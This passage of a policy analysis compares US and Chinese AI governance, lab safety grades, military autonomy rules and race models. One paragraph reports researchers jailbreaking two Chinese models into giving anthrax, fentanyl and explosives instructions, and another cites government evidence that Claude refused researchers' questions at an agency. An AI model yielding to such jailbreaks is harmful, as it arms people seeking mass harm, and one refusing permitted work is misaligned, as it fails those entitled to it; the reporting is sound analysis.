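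The rules for companies are also partly a tool of this control. A company that tests its chatbot for subversive answers is censoring for the state, so Chinese AI law is strict partly because the state itself is unrestrained. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which makes the two harder to separate. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that some of what the Chinese state calls AI safety is unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

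American agencies answer to courts, Congress and the press, though they have avoided the need for some warrants by buying data from commercial brokers. American companies can also refuse the government. Anthropic turned down a Pentagon demand for unrestricted use of its model over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. In Britain, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. A Chinese court would be very unlikely to rule against the police in such a case.

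This difference supports premise 5, that a rival's lead would be worse than the danger of continuing, more than it supports premise 2. A government that watches its citizens so closely may well be a worse owner of very powerful AI, but surveillance does not speed up frontier research. The difference matters for premise 2 mainly if Chinese leaders decide to take over the laboratories' chips for a secret project, since no court or newspaper could stop them. Qian's records suggest that private companies, not the state, have driven development so far.

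Russia's government faces about as few legal limits as China's. Sanctions, a shortage of chips and the emigration of programmers since 2022 hold back its AI research far more than any rule does, so it could not use a Western pause to take the lead.

### What the laboratories test and publish

Laboratories can do more about safety than the law requires, and the Future of Life Institute tries to measure how much they do. Its Summer 2026 index, published in July, covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell and the Chinese researcher Yi Zeng, graded the companies in six areas. The overall score is an average, with an A worth 4 and an F worth 0. The table shows three of the six areas. "Risk assessment" covers tests for dangerous capabilities, "current harms" covers safety benchmarks and the record of incidents, and "existential safety"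 covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

| Company | Owner's country | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | F | C- | F |
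| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | C- | F |
| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The five American-owned companies have an average grade of 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, though two of the Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, score higher than xAI. Mistral comes last although the European Union has some of the strictest AI law in the world, so a country's rules are a poor guide to its companies' grades.

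The Chinese companies' grades match what Chinese law covers. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud do better than Meta and xAI on current harms, which Chinese regulators care about, but fail on risk assessment, which the binding rules don't cover. None of the three Chinese companies has published a full safety framework, which states what capabilities a laboratory would consider too dangerous and how it would respond to them. The Future of Life Institute attributes their marks on safety frameworks largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own leadership on safety.

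These grades partly measure openness. Companies decide what to disclose, and the institute cannot check whether it is true. Answering the institute's survey is one of the 37 indicators, and four of the five American-owned companies answered it, but only one of the three Chinese companies did. Another indicator is endorsing the institute's own 2025 statement against superintelligence. The institute briefed the graders on Chinese regulation to make the comparison fairer, but a company that tests carefully and publishes nothing would still get a poor grade.

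SemiAnalysis looked only at disclosure. It reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine models had published results by launch. The firm gave no American figure, and its count includes many minor releases, so the 3.6% does not measure how far China is behind. More tellingly, it found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering all three of hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. The leading American companies have published safety reports for some of their major models.

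Chinese laboratories also do some safety work out of public view. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Chinese law requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Z.ai kept a public list of software flaws found by its model GLM-5.3, then took it down and said that future findings would go through state databases (Colville, *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*). Outsiders would probably hear less about a dangerous failure in China than about one in the United States, however carefully Chinese engineers had worked.

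Testing a model directly avoids this problem. Staff at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, got past the safeguards of two Chinese models with a prompting trick that OpenAI had blocked long before. DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max both gave them instructions for making anthrax, fentanyl and explosives, according to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*. The test was informal and covered only two models, but it suggests that the gap is not just in paperwork.

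Safety practice may be improving. In September and October 2026, *AI Safety in China*, published by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, carried headlines about a staged release of GLM-5.3, limits on hacking in Moonshot's Kimi and a new safety department at ByteDance. All of this came after the index's June cut-off. In May, however, Concordia AI reported from its safety tests that, across frontier models generally, safeguards against misuse were getting better but safety against loss of control had stalled.

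### Research ethics and the gene-edited babies

Chinese scientists study the dangers of frontier AI. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report by Concordia AI, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the subject and identified 11 key research groups. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has since published a framework of "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous capabilities.

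Chinese scientists concerned about AI risk have little independence. Chinese law puts charities under Communist Party leadership, and independent AI safety work has almost no money, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*. The article compares caring about AI risk in China to a hobby, whereas in San Francisco or London it can be a well-paid career. American researchers can also resign and warn the public, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic in September 2026. Such warnings have embarrassed American companies, which have mostly continued as before.

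People on both sides of the argument cite the biophysicist He Jiankui. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at chosen points. A third edited child was born the next year. He had tried to disable *CCR5*, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The twins' father had HIV, but doctors can prevent a father from passing on the virus by washing the sperm, so the twins ran the risks of editing for little medical benefit. The edits also failed to reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV.

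A Chinese state newspaper at first praised He Jiankui's work online, then deleted the article. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the work within a day or so. Investigators in Guangdong province concluded that He Jiankui had forged ethics papers and evaded supervision, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. It gave two colleagues lighter sentences. China's 2003 guidelines had forbidden pregnancies from edited embryos but set no penalty, so in December 2020 the legislature made implanting such embryos a crime, effective March 2021.

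People who think China is less scrupulous cite the weak oversight, the forged approvals and a scientific culture that rewarded being first. They also note that the authorities acted only after a worldwide outcry. Those who disagree point to the prison sentence and the new law. They add that an American professor at Rice University took part in the project, and that several American scientists knew of He's plans and did not raise the alarm publicly.

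He Jiankui's case is weak evidence either way about frontier AI. It shows that the Chinese state will punish a scientist who embarrasses it over work that brings the country no strategic advantage. If Chinese leaders wanted superintelligence, they would sponsor the research rather than police it. The case is better evidence about individual laboratories. A Chinese company that defied a clear government ban on some kind of training would face serious punishment, so if Beijing did agree to a limit, it could probably enforce it at home.

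### Public opinion and political pressure

Chinese people are more positive about AI than Americans or Britons. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,685 adults in 32 countries in April and May 2024. In China, 83% agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 46% in Britain and 39% in the United States. Ipsos warns that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and affluent than the country's general population. The Pew Research Center surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries, not including China, in the first half of 2025. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, among the highest shares of any country surveyed.

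In April 2023, just after the open letter that called for a six-month pause, Yi Zeng and colleagues ran a small online survey of 566 people in China. It came closer to measuring what people think of superintelligence than questions about products do. A little over a quarter supported the pause, but about nine in ten wanted an ethics and safety framework for large models used in public services. The sample was not representative, and people in China may be guarded when they answer surveys. Still, the answers do not suggest that the public is indifferent to safety.

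Public opinion has less influence in China because voters cannot remove the government. Pressure for caution comes from the leadership and is mostly about political order. Lee describes the American debate as safety versus speed and the Chinese debate as control versus speed. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk, beginning with hostile forces using fake video and automated accounts to stir up unrest. He recommended stronger Party leadership, better monitoring and more home-grown technology, but did not recommend slowing down.

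Other parts of the Chinese government push for speed. A national plan aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and similar products by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the danger of losing control of human-level AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. Xi Jinping has since given the subject more weight. According to Trivium China's *Regulating Open Source*, his speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 raised the existential risks of AI and called for new laws and systems to monitor risk. Trivium interprets the speech as putting long-term development and stability ahead of quickly building the most advanced model.

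American political pressure has been weak too, despite a more worried public. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* reports that senior officials in the Trump administration openly mocked AI safety until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's model Mythos showed how well AI could find and exploit software flaws. Unlike Chinese citizens, though, American voters can punish leaders who ignore the issue.

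### Two readings of China's refusal to slow down

When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". This is good evidence that China would use a Western pause to catch up. China also has no binding rule that would stop a company from training a more powerful model, and its government wants AI throughout the economy within a few years. The Center for a New American Security counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems in *Red Lines* (2026), so a Chinese pause would require restraint from more than one or two firms. Chinese military writing shows little support for restraint either. A serious accident at a Chinese laboratory would be one of the things most likely to change minds, but the government might hide it.

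The other reading is that Chinese leaders fear America much as Americans fear China. Amodei's proposal would slow American laboratories only as far as their lead allowed, and it would use export controls to keep that lead as large as possible. Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026) reports that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* saw a "hidden agenda" in the proposal to shut China out of advanced hardware and know-how. TC260's framework lists other countries' export controls among the safety risks of AI, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China argues in *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes the risk seriously but rejects the idea that its own progress is the problem.

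A Chinese official could also use American sources to argue premise 2 about the United States, which might look from Beijing like the country that will not stop. Trump said after the September summit that he still intended to outpace China. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause alone, in some cases because of what competitors might do.

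In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the US would need to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that the worry about China is less about measured capability than about psychology. She seems right that nobody has a specific lead in mind, but a lead of some months is short enough to be a reason for worry in itself.

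Premise 2 can still hold if mutual fear drives the competition, because both states will race if each expects the other to, as in the trust dilemma. But mutual fear weakens the claim that China would carry on because it has fewer scruples. A government that simply lacked scruples would refuse any slowdown, while a frightened one might accept a slowdown that did not keep it permanently in second place. China's response to Amodei does not show which description fits China, because his proposal was designed to keep China behind.

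## Limits on military AI when an opponent may not accept them

The fear of a less scrupulous rival is strongest in military AI, because a weapon that needs human approval to attack may lose to one that doesn't. The rival doesn't need frontier AI to exploit this. Russia, for instance, can fit cheap drones with software that recognises a tank. Ruben Brekelmans, as Dutch defence minister, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma". According to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*, they want responsible limits on military AI, but not limits that a less conscientious enemy could exploit.

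### What human control means

Human control over the use of force can mean that a person approves each attack, can stop an attack, or only sets the task.

| What the human does | American term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each attack | Semi-autonomous | An operator picks out a vehicle and the drone steers itself into it |
| Can stop an attack | Operator-supervised autonomous | A ship's gun fires at incoming missiles unless a sailor intervenes |
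| Only sets the task | Autonomous | A drone searches an area for enemy radars and attacks any it finds |

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that someone who only sets a weapon's task may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. Being able to stop an attack helps only if that person has time to notice a mistake. Such weapons are older than modern AI; Israel's Harpy, a drone that hunts radars, dates from the 1990s.

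People often use these terms interchangeably, Just Security warns. A government can therefore promise "human control" and mean any of the three.

### What four governments allow

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They need not exercise that judgment at the moment of attack, so the Pentagon may build weapons that choose their own targets. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts from this review supervised systems that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

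The Pentagon has since put more weight on speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" and directs officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. In June, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise Directive 3000.09 and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat. Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter how he would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or reduced the role of commanders' judgment.

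On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that it should be set up about a year later. An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for the work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Britain's 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This sounds stricter than the American rule, but the involvement can consist of setting the limits within which a weapon operates, so the British rule may allow much of what the American one does. The paper also commits Britain to keeping its nuclear weapons under human political control. JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive from 2024,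 turns the paper's ethical principles into duties for staff and makes named senior officers responsible for them.

In *Proceed with Caution* (2023), a House of Lords committee found that the UK government had not been as "ambitious, safe, responsible" as the title of its 2022 policy paper on military AI promised. The committee criticised the government for having no working definition of an autonomous weapon and called for a ban on AI in nuclear command and control. The government, which had argued that a narrow definition would soon be out of date, still declined to adopt one.

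In its 2018 AI strategy, the Pentagon accused China and Russia of investing in "applications that raise questions regarding international norms and human rights". The British government warns in its defence policy that adversaries may use AI in ways that Britain considers unlawful or unethical. In 2018 and 2022, both governments presented these concerns as a reason to adopt AI quickly and to use it more responsibly than their rivals. The 2026 American strategy gives much more weight to rapid adoption.

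China has called since 2018 for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Its definition is very narrow. In a paper for the UN talks it listed five basic features of such a weapon:

- it is lethal;
- no human intervenes at any point in its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills regardless of conditions and targets;
- it learns and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect.

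A drone that picks its own targets but has an off switch falls outside the definition in China's proposal. Few commanders would want a weapon with all five features the definition requires, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks. China would therefore give up very little under the proposal. China has published no military directive as detailed as the American one, so outsiders know less about what its commanders must do.

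Russia is more open about its reluctance. It holds that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons, according to The Insider (2026), a Russian news site. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a Russian diplomat who acknowledged in 2023 that many delegations put human control first, but added, "For the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different."

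The written policies of all four governments allow some weapons that choose their own targets, since even China would ban only an extreme kind. The Western policies add reviews and named officials, which could stop a bad weapon before it reaches the troops. Premise 2, that rivals face fewer constraints, is partly right, but the American constraints are procedures that the government can shorten, and it set out to do so in 2026.

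### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested whether an American company's ethics can limit the American armed forces. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other AI companies. It then sought permission for "all lawful uses" of Anthropic's model Claude, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

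Anthropic wanted two exceptions, one for fully autonomous weapons and one for mass domestic surveillance of Americans. Harris and Cho quote its reasons in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis for Congress. Anthropic considered current frontier models too unreliable for such weapons, and it called such surveillance "a violation of fundamental rights". The objection to weapons was about "today's" models, so it might lapse as models improve, but the objection to surveillance would not.

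The Pentagon feared that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people would die as a result. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon also has a democratic argument, since voters can remove a government that misuses force but not a company's executives. Anthropic could answer that a supplier may decline to sell a product for a use it thinks unsafe, and that the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere.

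After negotiations failed, Trump told federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two separate laws. Anthropic challenged both decisions, and the courts reached different conclusions.

In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, permanently blocked one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the ruling allowed the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, but not to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms and criticising it in public.

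On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that Hegseth's decision only had to be reasonable and that the law did not require hostile intent by Anthropic. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court also relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to influence the model through updates, and took into account refusals that Anthropic had later resolved.

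Anthropic asked the court in October to reconsider. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that companies would stop setting safeguards if the Pentagon could punish any it disliked. The challenge was still open in mid-November, which left contractors that use Claude for government work at legal risk. By 1 May, the Pentagon had agreements with xAI, Google and six other companies for AI in its classified systems.

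Anthropic's refusal therefore deprived the Pentagon of one supplier but did not stop it from using AI in weapons. The case shows a difference from China, where a company could hardly refuse the army in public, sue it and win even once. But it would do little to reassure a rival worried about American autonomous weapons. The Pentagon is still bound by American law and its own directive, but a single supplier cannot add lasting limits while others are willing to sell.

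### The understanding between Trump and Xi

On 19 November 2026 Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and discussed AI, among other matters. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that they had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails".

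The Chinese account is vaguer. Global Times (2026), relaying the state news agency Xinhua, reported that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The report did not mention military decisions or an agreement about them. Xi may have agreed to more than his officials published, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a specific promise.

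Even Bessent's version leaves the main terms unclear. His first phrase covers any military decision, down to a single drone strike, but his second covers only major actions. Later in the interview he said that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. A general who orders a thousand autonomous drones into battle would meet that standard, because a human launched the operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Neither side has announced inspections.

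President Joe Biden and Xi had reached a much clearer understanding in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published that commitment, though it also had no provision for inspection. A nuclear launch is a single, recognisable decision, and neither country had much to gain from handing it to a machine. A promise about "major military actions" would be harder to keep because it covers ordinary warfare, where both armed forces expect to gain from autonomy. Without agreed definitions, each side could also claim to be keeping it.

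The understanding is still modest evidence against the view that rivals will never discuss limits. Bessent denied that it had anything to do with competition, and in the same interview he insisted that the United States must stay ahead. He accepted mutual restraint on one use of AI but rejected any slowdown in developing it.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, a UN conference in Geneva failed to agree to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The conference was a review of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. About 100 countries supported binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

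*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a campaigner's account of the last night of the talks. Under the draft at about 2:00 a.m., states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The final text gives experts until 2028 to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that a binding agreement is "still open".

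At the conference, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea preferred a non-binding text, while China said it supported a new protocol or was ready to consider one, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. These positions do not fit a simple division between careful democracies and unscrupulous rivals. China may have risked little by its support, however, given its narrow definition and the near certainty that Russia would object. American diplomats cited the Trump–Xi talks on human control but would not commit to a binding treaty. In September, American and Russian delegations had removed from an earlier draft a requirement that a human check AI-chosen targets before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine (2026).

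The United States has also opposed weaker, non-binding measures. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that both countries voted against two UN resolutions on military AI in 2025. One dealt with the risks of AI in nuclear command systems and passed a General Assembly committee by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. A government that opposes such resolutions may only dislike the wording or the forum, but voting against them does little to persuade a rival that it would keep to a limit.

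### Whether limits cost military advantage

Human approval can cost an army staff, time and a reliable radio link, and these matter in different situations.

The staff are the easiest to provide. If each approval took a minute, approving 1,000 attacks in an hour would require about 17 people working without a break. That is a small number for a large army, although finding qualified people who understand each attack would be harder.

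The time needed for human approval is a harder problem. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 280 metres in ten seconds, so a defender facing several incoming drones may not have time to approve each shot. Armed forces therefore already let some defensive guns fire automatically under supervision. An attack on a building can usually wait a minute for approval. A rule that required approval for planned attacks but allowed automatic defence would avoid much of the harm from delay.

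The radio link has mattered most in Ukraine, where both sides jam the signals between drones and their pilots. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise a drone's success rate from 10–20% to about 70–80%. This is the best evidence that autonomy brings a military advantage. But the operator can often choose the target while the link works and leave only the last stretch of the flight to the software. This preserves most of the benefit, and a human still approves the attack.

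Other evidence from Ukraine is less relevant to removing humans from strike decisions than people sometimes suppose. Drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. That figure includes drones that people fly by hand, so it mainly shows the value of cheap weapons in large numbers. Both sides have used AI to help with surveillance, targeting and attacks, according to Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting*. RBC-Ukraine reports that Ukrainian operators increasingly give tasks to groups of drones, but manufacturers expect humans to keep deciding whether to strike. This might change if jamming improved enough to cut the link before an operator could choose a target.

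Limits also have military benefits. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had misidentified the Tornado as a missile, and the battery's crew, with little time to decide, trusted the system. An army that removes the human check needs software that makes fewer such mistakes than a rushed crew does. The case also shows that approval under pressure may be little better than none. Antena 3 reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war, an average of more than one every 90 seconds. Many people can review targets at once, but that rate raises doubt about how carefully they do it.

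The law of war requires commanders to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid disproportionate harm. A commander who does not know where a weapon will strike cannot easily make those judgments. An enemy might gain by ignoring the law in a particular battle, so obeying it is not always a military advantage, but it matters more in an alliance. Britain, for instance, would find it harder to share targets and air defences with American forces whose weapons broke British rules, and the United States relies on allies' bases and intelligence in most of its wars.

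If only one state keeps humans in the decision to attack, it would probably lose little in planned attacks, but more when defending against massed drones or when jamming cuts every communication link. To prepare for an enemy without this limit, the state could develop and test an autonomous attack mode for its drones without using it, since switching a drone from human-approved to autonomous attacks may take only a software update. But such preparation would make any shared limit hard to trust, because an inspector who examined the drone in peacetime could not tell which mode it would use in war.

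## How rivalry lowers the care each side takes

An army may prepare its drones for autonomous attack because it guesses that the enemy might do the same, and laboratories and governments can drop precautions in frontier research on a similar guess about their rivals. If precautions slow the work and the first to finish gains most, each competitor has a reason to take slightly fewer of them, and a stronger reason if it expects the others to do so. The danger of going on then depends on how hard the rivals compete, which matters for premise 5, that a rival's lead would be worse than that danger.

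### A race in which precautions cost speed

The best-known model of this effect is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

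A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. At μ = 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible ability to the highest.

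Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But with probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and then it has only made disaster more likely by ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. Teams stop lowering their safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*) when μ is less than *en*, and zero otherwise.

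If two teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 1 both start at a safety of 0.8, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 gains 0.008 and loses 0.005 in expected payoff, so it cuts. At 0.5 the gain and the loss are both 0.005, so the teams stop cutting, and the chance of disaster is even. Each team's expected payoff is then 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had taken full precautions.

If one team took full precautions while the other stayed at 0.5, the careful team's chance of winning would fall from 50% to 12.5% and its expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.125. The risk of disaster would fall only from 50% to about 44%, because the careless team would usually win. With these numbers, the model supports the argument against holding back alone, but both teams would also have a good reason to want an agreement.

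The calculation changes if every team knows every other team's capability. Let Δ be the gap between the best two teams. To overtake the leader, the runner-up must set its safety at least Δ below the leader's safety *s*, so it would win with a safety of about *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader's success is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it. The runner-up does better by overtaking whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader must keep *s* at or below Δ/*e* to stay ahead. The average gap is μ/(*n* + 1), which makes the average risk 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when μ is less than *e*. A longer formula covers larger values of μ, for which some leaders can be completely safe without being overtaken. The table gives the risk of disaster for μ = 1.

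| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Knowing more about who is ahead raises the risk. A team that knows nothing may well be ahead, so cutting corners could spoil a race it was going to win. A runner-up that knows it is behind has no such victory to spoil, so it will undercut any leader who takes more care than the gap between them allows. Wide gaps still let the leader be careful, but narrow gaps are more common. With two teams at *e* = 1, the average gap is one third, so the winner's average safety is also one third, compared with one half when nobody knows anything.

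If this is right, published comparisons of American and Chinese models may do some harm, because each side can learn from them how close the race is. But Armstrong and colleagues note that keeping capabilities secret can make it harder to build trust, and therefore to reach agreements.

In the two-team cases, enmity affects the risk more than information does. Halving enmity lowers the risk from 0.50 to zero when the teams have no information, and from 0.67 to 0.42 when they have full information. Premise 5 is largely a claim that *e* is high. A politician who persuades the country that a Chinese lead would be ruinous also gives its laboratories a reason to take less care, whether or not the claim is true.

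Competitors can lower their enmity, *e*, by sharing what the winner gets. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge by every company to give away part of any enormous profits. If companies start at *e* = 1 and consider money lost to good causes 40% as bad as a disaster, a pledge of 62.5% of the profits halves *e*. Governments would find this harder to copy, because a state that fears military defeat cares about power, which is harder to divide than money.

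These probabilities are not forecasts. The model assumes that teams know how dangerous their conduct is, and a laboratory that underestimated the danger would take even fewer precautions. The model also excludes governments that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, because *e* cannot exceed 1.

### Luck, secrecy and competing states

In the Oxford model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) applies the model to two states and adds luck. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability exp(*mk*₁)/(exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)), where *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. At *m* = 0 each state has a 50% chance of winning, whatever the scores. At *m* = 6 a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. For very large *m* the state with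 the higher score is almost certain to win.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is worthwhile only if it changes who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is riskier when both states know each other's capability than when each knows only its own, but only if decisiveness is high, so that luck matters less. In their main example, this happens above *m* = 6. Below that, knowing each other's capability lowers the risk, because states that are far apart in capability compete less, and this outweighs the fiercer competition between states that are close.

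It is hard to say how decisive the competition in AI is. Decisiveness is expected to be high when a new technology is a further version of an existing one. Much progress in frontier AI fits that description, because it has come from training larger versions of familiar systems. But a new method, such as the reasoning models, could still let a weaker laboratory win. States also lack full information about each other, because they can test each other's released models but not the unreleased ones.

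Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 the American total was over 1,000. South Africa developed nuclear weapons in secret, and no rival hurried to match a programme whose progress it could not see. The cases fit the model but do not test it, because the researchers chose them and there is only one for each combination of gap and secrecy.

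The atomic bomb is a better example of lost caution, and it shows that a state can give up caution even when its rival is making little progress. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results on fission. Once success looked likely, the American government spent heavily on the project. The physicist Edward Teller had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was improbable, but some unease remained until the first test in July 1945. The physicists had hurried partly because they feared a German bomb, but Germany never built one. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

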